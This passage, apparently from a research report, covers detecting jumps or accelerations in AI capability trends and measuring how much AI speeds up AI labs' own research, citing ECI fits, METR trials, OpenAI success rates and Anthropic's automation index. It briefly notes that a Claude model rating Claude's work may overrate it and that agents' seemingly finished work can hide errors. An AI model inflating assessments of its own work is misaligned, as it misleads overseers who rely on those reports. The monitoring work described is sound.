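Once a developer has tests that still separate strong models, it can compare each new model with the trend to look for a jump or a change of pace. In a jump, a single model scores far above the line through earlier models. In a change of pace, the line becomes steeper, and each model scores only slightly above the old line.

A much larger training run can cause a jump. If AI starts to speed up AI research, progress may not jump, because the help grows gradually and each model arrives a few weeks sooner or turns out a little better than it otherwise would have. A developer that looks only for jumps could miss this change of pace.

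### Forecasting a score before the test

A score is surprising only in comparison with a forecast, and staff should write the forecast down before they see the result. The simplest forecast extends the recent trend. If the best models gain 15 ECI points a year, a model released three months after the last one should score 3.75 points higher. If it scores 9 points higher instead, the residual, which is the difference between the result and the forecast, is 5.25 points.

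Staff then compare the residual with its standard error, the typical size of the forecast's mistakes. Suppose testing errors are usually about 2 points, ordinary differences between models about 1.2, and the uncertainty in the trend line about 0.9. If these are independent, the standard error is the square root of 2² + 1.2² + 0.9², or 2.5 points. The new model scored 5.25 points above the forecast, which is 2.1 standard errors. The trend rises 1.25 points a month, so the model is also about four months ahead of it.

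An ordinary model would score this high less than 2% of the time. But a company that tests 20 ordinary models has about a 30% chance of seeing at least one such score, so it should retest the model before drawing conclusions.

GPT-6 Astra's results on puzzle games, for example, looked like a leap, but its overall score was almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of record-setting models since September 2024, using data from two days before Astra's release. The line gave a score of 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% chance that the next record model would score between 162.0 and 170.8. Astra scored 166. The range was wide enough that Astra could have been almost five months ahead of the line and still fallen within it.

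A trend over time does not account for how much a company spent on training. Ho and colleagues model ability as *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing used in training and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at about 0.17 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that *b* rose by about 0.3 a year among leading models. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year on the same scale.

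Suppose a company trains its next model six months later with ten times the computing:

- The trend over time predicts a gain of about 0.28.
- The formula predicts 0.17 × ln 10 + 0.15, or about 0.54.

A model that gained 0.54 would look six months ahead of the first forecast but match the second exactly. The second forecast is uncertain too, since the estimates of *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. A developer can improve on it by estimating *k* from small training runs that use its own methods. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 in 2023. It predicted the model's final training loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power GPT-4 used, and the model's success on part of a coding test from runs that used at most a thousandth.

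Spending was one reason Claude Mythos Preview was hard to judge. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the model seemed to make about six months of progress in two months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four possible explanations. The first is that the score was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. The second is an unusually large increase in computing, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. The third is that models are learning general skills that help with tasks of any length, and the fourth is that AI is making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two most plausible.

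Outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and got a score of about 161, roughly on the industry's trend. This is consistent with Anthropic's chart. As a reader pointed out to Todd, both results came from the same data, and a company that has been behind can rise far above its own trend just by catching up with the others.

Later models help distinguish these explanations. After a one-off increase in computing, progress should return to its earlier slope, while a feedback loop should keep pushing models further above the old line. The next two models to set ECI records, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored 1.6 and 0.5 points above Epoch AI's line, well within the usual scatter. These scores are some evidence against a feedback loop across the industry, though the line was fitted partly to them. They are weak evidence about Anthropic alone, for which METR later estimated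 a 1.9-fold speedup.

### How rare jumps are

The same residual is stronger evidence in a field where jumps are common. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, looked for jumps in 37 historical technology trends and measured each in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the 1987 discovery of a material that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. Five more were worth between ten and a hundred years.

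If the trends covered a century each on average (a round number for illustration), ten large jumps would mean one per 370 years of trend, or a chance of about 0.3% a year for each trend. The researchers picked many of the trends because they expected to find jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

A century of progress is far too high a bar for AI, where four months could matter. The ECI's history is more relevant, though it is short. Epoch AI draws one trend line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for older kinds of model. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line started 4.7 points above the other, equal to almost nine months of progress at the older pace. None of the 13 record-setting reasoning models since then has been more than 1.7 points above the reasoning-model line.

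That is one clear jump among the 23 models on the two lines, or about 4%. The model that was 2.1 standard errors above its forecast may have a real four-month lead. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a model with such a lead is about nine times as likely to get that score as an ordinary one. Given the base rate of 1 in 23, or odds of 1 to 22, the chance that the lead is real is about 29%. That justifies more testing, but the model is still more likely to be ordinary.

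Computing power and research effort should affect the starting odds of a jump. Some safety plans assume that abilities won't jump by much as long as these inputs grow smoothly. If a company has just scaled up its training run twentyfold, a jump is less surprising and less worrying as a sign of a feedback loop.

### Finding a bend in the line

To test for a change of pace, analysts fit a line that can bend once:

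score = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *t* is time and *τ* is the date of the bend. The slope is *b* before that date and *b* + *c* after it, so the acceleration factor is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. A computer tries many dates, fits the best bent line for each and keeps the date whose line has the smallest errors.

Epoch AI used this method to find the near-doubling of pace in April 2024. It fitted a line with a bend to the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fit best. Progress after that date was 1.85 times as fast as before (15.46/8.34).

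A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is a bent line with a bend of zero. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line did better on both. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the data, the bent line did better in 90% of them on one score and about 80% on the other. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% range for the factor is 1.3 to 3.1, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

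This date is puzzling because reasoning models, the obvious cause, did not arrive until September. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for time horizons. The fitted bend in that trend falls in February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend.

The method may explain some of the gap. The two halves of a bent line have to meet, so it can't represent a jump. If progress jumps and also becomes steeper, the best fit is a bend some time before the jump. Epoch AI's later analysis fits two separate lines. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the older line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. The change could therefore have happened in September even though the fitted bend is much earlier. A developer should try both kinds of fit before looking for a cause.

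The choice of fit and data also changes the acceleration factor:

| Analysis | Measure | Kind of fit | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI | One line with a bend | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | ECI | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 2.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, data from 2023 | Their original scale | One line with a bend | 1.95 |
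| Ho and colleagues, with older data | Their original scale | One line with a bend | About 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | METR's time horizon | One line with a bend | 1.4 |

All five show a speedup, but a threshold of two would give different verdicts.

The real trend may also be a curve. Ho and colleagues admit that a single bend is a simplification and that real accelerations might be more gradual. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each shape to early data, measured how well it predicted later scores, then added one more data point and repeated this. This is a better test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit the noise in past data and still forecast badly. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of four measures. Several accelerating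 curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a single growth rate from the data.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, and progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

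*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) offers a less dramatic reading, treating progress as a series of S-shaped curves, one for the basic models and another for reasoning, each of which eventually flattens. On this account, an acceleration marks the start of a new curve and ends when that curve matures. The paper projected that reasoning would soon pass the steepest part of its curve. However, it used few models and judged the fit on the same data used to make it, which can't show where a curve will flatten. The ECI line was still straight when Astra came out. Even so, the idea is a useful warning against assuming that a faster pace will last.

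### How long a change of pace takes to show

In the earlier example, the old pace was 15 points a year. If the pace doubles, the new line moves away from the old one by 1.25 points a month. With a standard error of 2.5 points, it takes about four months for a typical model's score to be two standard errors above the old line. Since half of the models will score lower than the typical one, a developer that wants an 80% chance of seeing a score that far above the line has to wait almost six months.

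The delay depends on the size of the change and the precision of the tests. The typical delay is eight months if the pace rises by 50%, and two months if it triples. Halving the standard error halves the delay. Fitting a slope through several models helps a little. With one new model a month and independent errors, the evidence for a doubled pace reaches 2.7 standard errors after four months, compared with 2 from the last model alone.

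The arrival of reasoning models shows a similar delay. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, four points above the trend line for older kinds of models. It did not stand out, because the 90% range for the next model on that trend went up to 137.7. The full o1 stood out three months later, scoring 142.7 against an upper limit of about 139. Epoch AI drew these ranges with hindsight. A forecaster at the time would have had less data and probably a wider range.

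Ho and colleagues studied the delay by simulating a change of pace. In their main example, they invented 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty and 600 models spread over ten years, whose abilities rose at a steady rate until 2027 and twice as fast afterwards. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, discarded scores near 0% or 100%, and estimated the models' abilities using only the remaining scores. Then they fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' estimated abilities and counted an acceleration as detected if the slopes before and after the bend differed by more than a set ratio.

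With moderate noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months. They then varied the conditions:

- Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.
- Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.
- The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because the method needs a few models after the bend in any case.

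The method's speed came with frequent false alarms. When the invented data contained no acceleration, the method found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If there is a 10% chance that the pace has really doubled, and the method catches every real doubling, the chance that an alarm is correct is only about 23% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

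The method can also fail to flag a speedup. On real data, it estimated the 2024 speedup at 1.95, just below the threshold of two. The quick detection also relied on having 60 models a year. A company that releases six a year will take longer to detect a speedup unless it includes unreleased models in its analysis.

### How the analysis can create or hide a change

The starting date can greatly affect the result. Epoch AI's line for older kinds of models begins with GPT-4, which was about three points above that line when it came out. Starting with an unusually strong model flattens the early slope and makes the later speedup look larger. This may partly explain why Epoch AI found an earlier pace of 6 points a year in this analysis but 8.3 in the one that went back to 2021. A developer should publish the factor for several starting dates.

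Analysts also often keep only the models that set records. Some of those models were lucky, and luck tends to raise the top score more when more models are tested. If testing errors are typically 2 points, the best of five equally good models will score about 2.3 points above its true ability on average, and the best of 20 will score about 3.7 points above. A company that goes from testing five models to testing 20 therefore appears to gain about 1.4 points without any progress.

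Fitting the trend only to record-setting models can also hide a slowdown. No model in Epoch AI's data set a record between 9 June and 1 September 2026. Claude Opus 5, released in late July, scored about two points below the trend, but it wasn't used to fit the line. Epoch AI's April report addressed this problem by repeating its analysis on every main numbered release from three companies, and on the best score available each day, and its main conclusions still held.

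Release dates can mislead because a model may have been ready for months. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year in the laboratory and cuts its delay before release from six months to two over the course of a year. Its public models show 16 months of progress in 12, so its pace appears to rise to 20 points a year. Delaying a release for safety reasons makes progress appear slower. Developers can avoid these errors by dating each model from the end of its training.

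The units also affect how large a jump or change of pace appears. The ECI has no natural zero, so a percentage increase in the score means nothing. A rise from 150 to 165 is 10%, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same rise would be 30%. That subtraction would not change the acceleration factor, which compares differences in scores, but stretching one part of the scale more than another would. Time horizons do have a natural zero, but the choice of scale still matters. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months gains one hour, then two, then four, which looks like acceleration in hours but a steady pace on a logarithmic scale.

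Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, give a striking example. They tested how well 20 models could design AI experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code and ran them. They scored the same runs in two ways:

| Measure | What it compares with the best human expert | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | How little computing the model needs to reach the same result | 14 months before December 2025, 3 months since |
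| Performance multiplier | How good the model's final result is | 14.6 months throughout |

The first measure shows a very clear break and the second shows no significant one. The two can differ because results improve slowly late in a run. A model that matches the expert's final result in a quarter of the time has a compute multiplier of 4, but its own final result might be only 10% better.

Neither measure is wrong, but the first is more useful to a company whose research is held back by a shortage of computing power. If a threshold refers to "twice the pace" without naming the unit, the same experiments would meet it on one measure and miss it on the other. The test also had only eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's score.

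### Whether "emergent abilities" come from the metric

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, which would make them impossible to forecast from smaller models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose steeply in the larger ones. Wei's team collected dozens of such cases.

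Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If an answer has ten parts, a model that gets 70% of parts right will get the whole answer right only 3% of the time, while one that gets 95% of parts right will do so 60% of the time. Scores on a test that gives no partial credit therefore stay near zero and then rise steeply.

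As evidence, they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, and the improvement became smooth. When they used more test questions, small models did slightly better than chance where they had seemed to fail completely. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks look as if they had emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

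One reply is that partial credit can hide the point at which a model becomes useful, because users often need the whole answer. A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run at all. Another reply is that the scoring method doesn't explain every jump. A team at Tsinghua University led by Zhengxiao Du reported in 2024 that models stayed at chance level on some tasks until their training loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring.

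Schaeffer's team makes a strong case that many of the surprises were avoidable, but the jumps can still be harmful. Developers should therefore use partial-credit scores to forecast when an ability will arrive and complete-success scores to judge its effects. For a dangerous task, they could score each step separately while the model still fails the whole task every time.

### Testing during training

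A developer can test the checkpoints it saves during training, which gives it many more data points than testing only its releases. These tests can show whether an ability grew steadily or appeared within a short stretch of training. If staff run them as training proceeds, they can also spot a jump early and pause the run to investigate.

Testing every checkpoint on everything would be expensive, so a company can run cheap tests on all of them and long tasks on only a few. If two distant checkpoints differ sharply on a long task, it can test one halfway between them, then repeat the process in the half where the change occurred. With 64 checkpoints, six such tests are enough to locate the change, provided the ability doesn't come and go. Staff should first give every checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning, since an early one may fail only because it hasn't learned to follow instructions.

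The training loss is easier to monitor, because the developer already calculates it. In the first stage of training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over everything it reads. A sharp departure from the predicted loss can reveal a fault in the training run or an unusually effective new method. But a smooth loss doesn't rule out a sudden change.

The reason is that the loss is an average. Suppose only one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw. When the model learns that skill, its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The average falls by 4/100,000, or 0.00004, which is too little to notice if the loss normally moves by 0.01 between checkpoints. A model can also learn thousands of skills, each suddenly but at different times, while the average falls smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues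 proposed in 2023 that this may be why large models show such regular trends.

A skill that helps with a lot of text is easier to see in the loss. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic led by Catherine Olsson studied how language models learn to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. The parts of the model that do this formed quickly, early in training, and left a visible bump in the loss. A developer could make rarer skills visible by tracking the loss separately on the kinds of text that matter most, such as security reports, mathematical proofs or records of AI experiments.

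Looking inside the model may give developers more notice of a jump. In some small networks that learn arithmetic, accuracy on new problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did the arithmetic, and found that the mechanism had been forming gradually before accuracy rose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect such transitions and to find internal signs of them in advance. This would be harder with a large model. Nanda's team knew which skill to look for and could understand the whole mechanism, whereas a developer's staff would first have to guess which ability is about to appear.

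## Measuring how much the system speeds up AI research

Trends in test scores can show that models are improving faster, but not whether AI is the reason. To find that out, a developer has to study its own research, where a new model's effects usually appear first and where the developer already keeps records of code, experiments and computing.

The speedup is still hard to measure. A new model makes certain tasks faster, which may make researchers faster, which may make the whole organisation faster, which may make its models improve faster. Most of the gain can disappear at any of these steps.

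### How a tenfold gain shrinks

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If 60% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The work that AI doesn't speed up is the bottleneck, and it limits the gain however fast the rest becomes:

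| Share of work sped up | Overall speedup if that share is 10 times faster | If that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A model that can help with more kinds of work often speeds up research more than one that does the same work faster. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes 2.2 times faster. Doubling the AI's speed raises that figure only to 2.3, while extending the tenfold speedup to 80% of the work raises it to 3.6.

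The share *s* has to be the share of working time *before* AI arrived. Afterwards, the accelerated work takes up only 13% of the time (0.06/0.46), and using that figure would badly underestimate the gain. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they do more of the work that AI has sped up, such as running experiments. Some of the extra experiments are useful, so the gain can be larger than the formula gives.

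Here is the whole chain with invented figures:

1. AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster, so the researcher works 2.2 times as fast.
2. Researchers' own work accounts for half the time a project takes. The other half goes on waiting for training runs, reviews and decisions. Projects finish 1.4 times as fast.
3. Better methods produce half of the company's progress, and growth in computing produces the other half at its old rate. The models improve 1.2 times as fast.

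A researcher in this company could truthfully report a tenfold speedup on most of her work while the company's models were improving only 20% faster. Real figures show a similar gap. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff said they were about 12 times as productive with its best internal model. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled.

### What the instruments measure

| Instrument | What it measures | How it can mislead |
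|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Time spent on tasks with and without AI | People may refuse to work without AI |
| Staff survey | How much faster people think they are | They have to imagine doing the work without AI |
| Share of code written by AI | Who produced the code | The code may be longer, less important or harder to check |
| Success on real research tasks | How often agents finish what staff give them | Staff change what they delegate |
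| Rating of who leads the work | How much people have handed over | It depends on the rater, and it isn't a speed |
| Matched teams | What whole teams produce with and without the new model | There are few teams, and they share discoveries |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code, and writing code used to take a quarter of its researchers' time. Even if the AI's code took no time to write or check, the researchers would work only 1.25 times as fast. The AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which raises its share without speeding up important work.

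Counts of AI activity don't show how much of that activity was useful. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output, measured in tokens, in June 2026 as in November 2025. That figure covers all the text and code the models wrote, whether or not it was useful. In September, OpenAI wrote that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output", but the figure measures running time, including any time spent on bad ideas.

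Asking people what they would trade for AI tools can work better than asking how many times faster they have become. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with the agents produce about as much as 100 without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If output grows more slowly than headcount, the implied gain is smaller. The answers are hypothetical, but weighing one resource against another is easier than imagining a year of work without AI.

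In another poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The question closely resembles OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI research, which compares a model's help with that of a very good mid-career engineer. The sample is small, but a poll that follows a threshold's wording is more useful than a general question about productivity.

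### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who uses AI or which tasks they use it for, so the people who like AI best don't all end up on one side of the comparison. The best-known example for programming is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR published in July 2025. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When it was allowed, the programmers usually used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

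The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer with AI. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39% longer, but the data did not support the expected saving.

This trial is out of date because today's models are far stronger. It also tested people who knew their projects unusually well, which left the AI less to contribute. But it still gives a strong reason to check staff surveys against other evidence, because the programmers were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them in work they had just done.

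METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. In the raw data, AI reduced working time by about 18% for programmers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than in the raw data. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept some tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it.

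Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of all jobs and doesn't affect the rest. If all the jobs would take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the total time. But if programmers keep 60% of the jobs that AI helps with out of the trial, those jobs make up only 29% of what remains, and the measured saving is only 14%. As AI improves, people hold back more of these jobs and the error grows.

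METR also found that many programmers now run several agents at once, which makes the time per job misleading. Suppose a programmer who used to finish one job in two hours now starts four together and finishes them all in three. Each job takes 50% longer from start to finish, but the programmer completes 2.7 times as many per hour.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by comparing the new model with the previous one instead of with no AI. Staff are more likely to accept this, and it shows what the new model adds. The developer can also randomise by person or week and count everything finished in that time, which accounts for agents working in parallel.

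Randomising whole teams comes closer to measuring the organisation's real pace. The company pairs teams with similar staff, work and past results, then randomly picks one team in each pair to get the new model first. The outcome measured should be something the company values, such as how much each team's improvements reduce the computing needed to train an equally good model.

The main difficulty is the small number of teams. If their output typically varies by 30% around the average, a simple comparison of ten teams with ten others has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a doubling easily, but an effect would have to be almost 40% to have an 80% chance of being clearly detected. Pairing teams well makes the comparison more precise. However, a tool that one team builds with the new model may soon help the team still waiting for the model, which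 makes the effect harder to detect.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI published reports in September and November 2026 on how AI was speeding up its own research. In the September report, the company said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

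The supporting data show more modest typical results. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given its coding agents, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the most recent six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

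The November report continued the series with an updated method, according to Naam. It estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Real work provides better evidence than a benchmark, but the large rise doesn't necessarily mean that the models became twice as good. OpenAI warned that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours*, 2026). That change could explain part of the gain, because success rates vary widely between kinds of task. For example, if a company delegated only the monitoring of training runs (79% success) and code for running finished models (25%), and raised the share of monitoring from 10% to 40%, its overall success rate would rise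 from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the model.

The success rate may also stay flat while models improve, if researchers give better models more ambitious work. Grouping tasks by length helps, though two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A developer can partly correct for this by calculating every month's rate with the same mix of task types. It could also run each new model on a fixed set of old tasks.

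Success rates should also account for uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and the other 30 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. An AI judge may also count work as successful when it only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently completed work can contain mistakes that people have to correct. Human experts should therefore check a random sample of the AI judge's verdicts, especially the successes.

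The time an agent saves also depends on how long a person spends checking its results and redoing the failures, so a success rate alone doesn't measure speedup. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and the result takes half an hour to check. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the person spends 2.8 hours on average (0.5 + 0.77 × 3). At 46%, this falls to 2.1 hours, so doubling the success rate raises the saving from 6% to 29%. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the person loses time even at the higher rate. Success rates of 46% and 35% could therefore save a lot of time in monitoring, where mistakes show up quickly, and very little in work that is slow to check.

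OpenAI divides its evidence into research inputs, process and outputs. The inputs grew much faster than the outputs. By October, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays (46 hours) per researcher each day, eleven times as much as in May. This is equivalent to about two agents running around the clock.

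On the output side, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio of the two rates is 1.17, which is not a proper acceleration factor because the periods differ, but it is far below an elevenfold increase. Much of the new agent time was also too recent to have affected any finished model.

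One of OpenAI's more persuasive signs that AI was speeding up its research is that researchers asked people for less technical help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken up the questions. This doesn't measure the speedup, but it suggests that agents had removed a source of delay, and it doesn't rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity.

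### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has an index of how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The index weights tasks by human working time, so that a hundred trivial jobs don't outweigh one large project. By this measure, Claude's share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

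This index can show when an agent starts to lead larger jobs. OpenAI's success rates might miss that change, because an agent can become very good at small jobs while people still plan everything. However, the share of work that Claude leads doesn't equal the percentage by which research speeds up. If the work that Claude led had previously taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the bottleneck formula would give a speedup of 1.35. Time spent supervising Claude reduces that gain, while Claude's help on work that people still lead adds to it.

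Anthropic's models supplied some of the ratings. This saves a lot of reading, but a new Claude may overrate work done by Claude, or apply a looser standard than its predecessor did. Either could raise the index even if the work hadn't changed. To test for this, Anthropic could have the same frozen model rate both the February and August records. It could also have researchers and another company's model rate a random sample without seeing the date or Claude's rating.

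thezvi cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. The index rose fast early on, but the remaining work may be harder to automate. Under the bottleneck formula, if automated work takes no time, the maximum speedup is 10 at 90% automation and 100 at 99%. A forecast of research speed therefore depends mostly on the part of the curve that nobody has yet observed.

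### When nobody has specified the task

Much of the remaining work is deciding what to investigate and whether the results mean anything. A developer could test how well agents do this by giving them the research questions behind several unpublished papers, so that they can't already have learned the answers, and asking the researchers who wrote them to judge the agents' results.

Two papers would be too few, because an agent that succeeded 70% of the time would still fail on both in 9% of tests. The original authors may also favour their own approach to a question, although they probably understand its pitfalls better than anyone else. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers by human researchers who had the same question and budget, and hide each paper's authorship from the judges.

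Agents still seem weak at this kind of work. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful, Newsroom America reported. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement and credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Their answers were more mixed for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

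These recollections come from a few people, but they are useful to collect. A developer could list the ideas behind each new model and record who or what first proposed each one, who made it work, and how long a person would probably have needed to find it. If agents begin to supply more of the important ideas, that would be a larger change than another rise in the share of code they write.

### When the loop keeps itself going

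AI can speed up research once without starting a self-sustaining loop. A company's rate of progress might double and then stay there. The rate keeps rising only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Economists study this with models of how research effort turns into new ideas, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, is about the economics of this loop. A common starting point is a model of growth that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s. Applied to AI, it makes the growth rate of AI's efficiency *A* depend on research effort *R*:

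growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *c* is a constant, *λ* is how much extra effort helps and *β* is how quickly improvements become harder to find. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. If a 1% rise in *A* raises effective research effort by *ε*%, the pace keeps increasing only when *λ* × *ε* is greater than *β*.

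Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. If AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to its efficiency, *ε* is 1, so the loop passes the test. Each doubling of *A* then raises the pace by about 15%.

Partial automation can reverse the result. At the company where AI does 60% of the work ten times faster, making the AI another 1% faster speeds up the work as a whole by only about 0.13%, because AI's work now takes up 13% of the time. With *ε* at 0.13, *λ* × *ε* is 0.08, which is far below *β*, so each further doubling of *A* would lower the pace by about 20%. Research would still be faster than it was without AI, but the loop would fade unless AI took over more of the remaining work.

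The conditions for a self-sustaining loop are therefore demanding:

- AI has to do nearly all the work, or its share has to keep growing.
- Additional AI researchers have to do something useful that the existing ones aren't already doing.
- New improvements can't become harder to find too quickly.
- Computing for experiments has to keep up. If it doesn't, faster researchers spend more of their time waiting and *ε* falls.

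A developer can roughly estimate *ε* by comparing teams that use successive models, and *β* from records of how much effort each past efficiency gain required. Both may change as the work changes. A measured speedup of two can occur in either a growing loop or a fading one, so the developer also needs to know what happens after the next improvement.

### Separating AI's share from everything else

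To judge the loop, or a threshold that requires AI to be responsible for the acceleration, a company has to estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused. This is called attribution, and the usual method is to subtract the effects of other causes.

Suppose a company's progress rises from 10 points a year to 20. Using small training runs, staff estimate that faster growth in computing explains 2 of the 10 extra points. They then train small models on the old and new data, keeping computing and methods fixed, and estimate that better data explains another 1.5 points.

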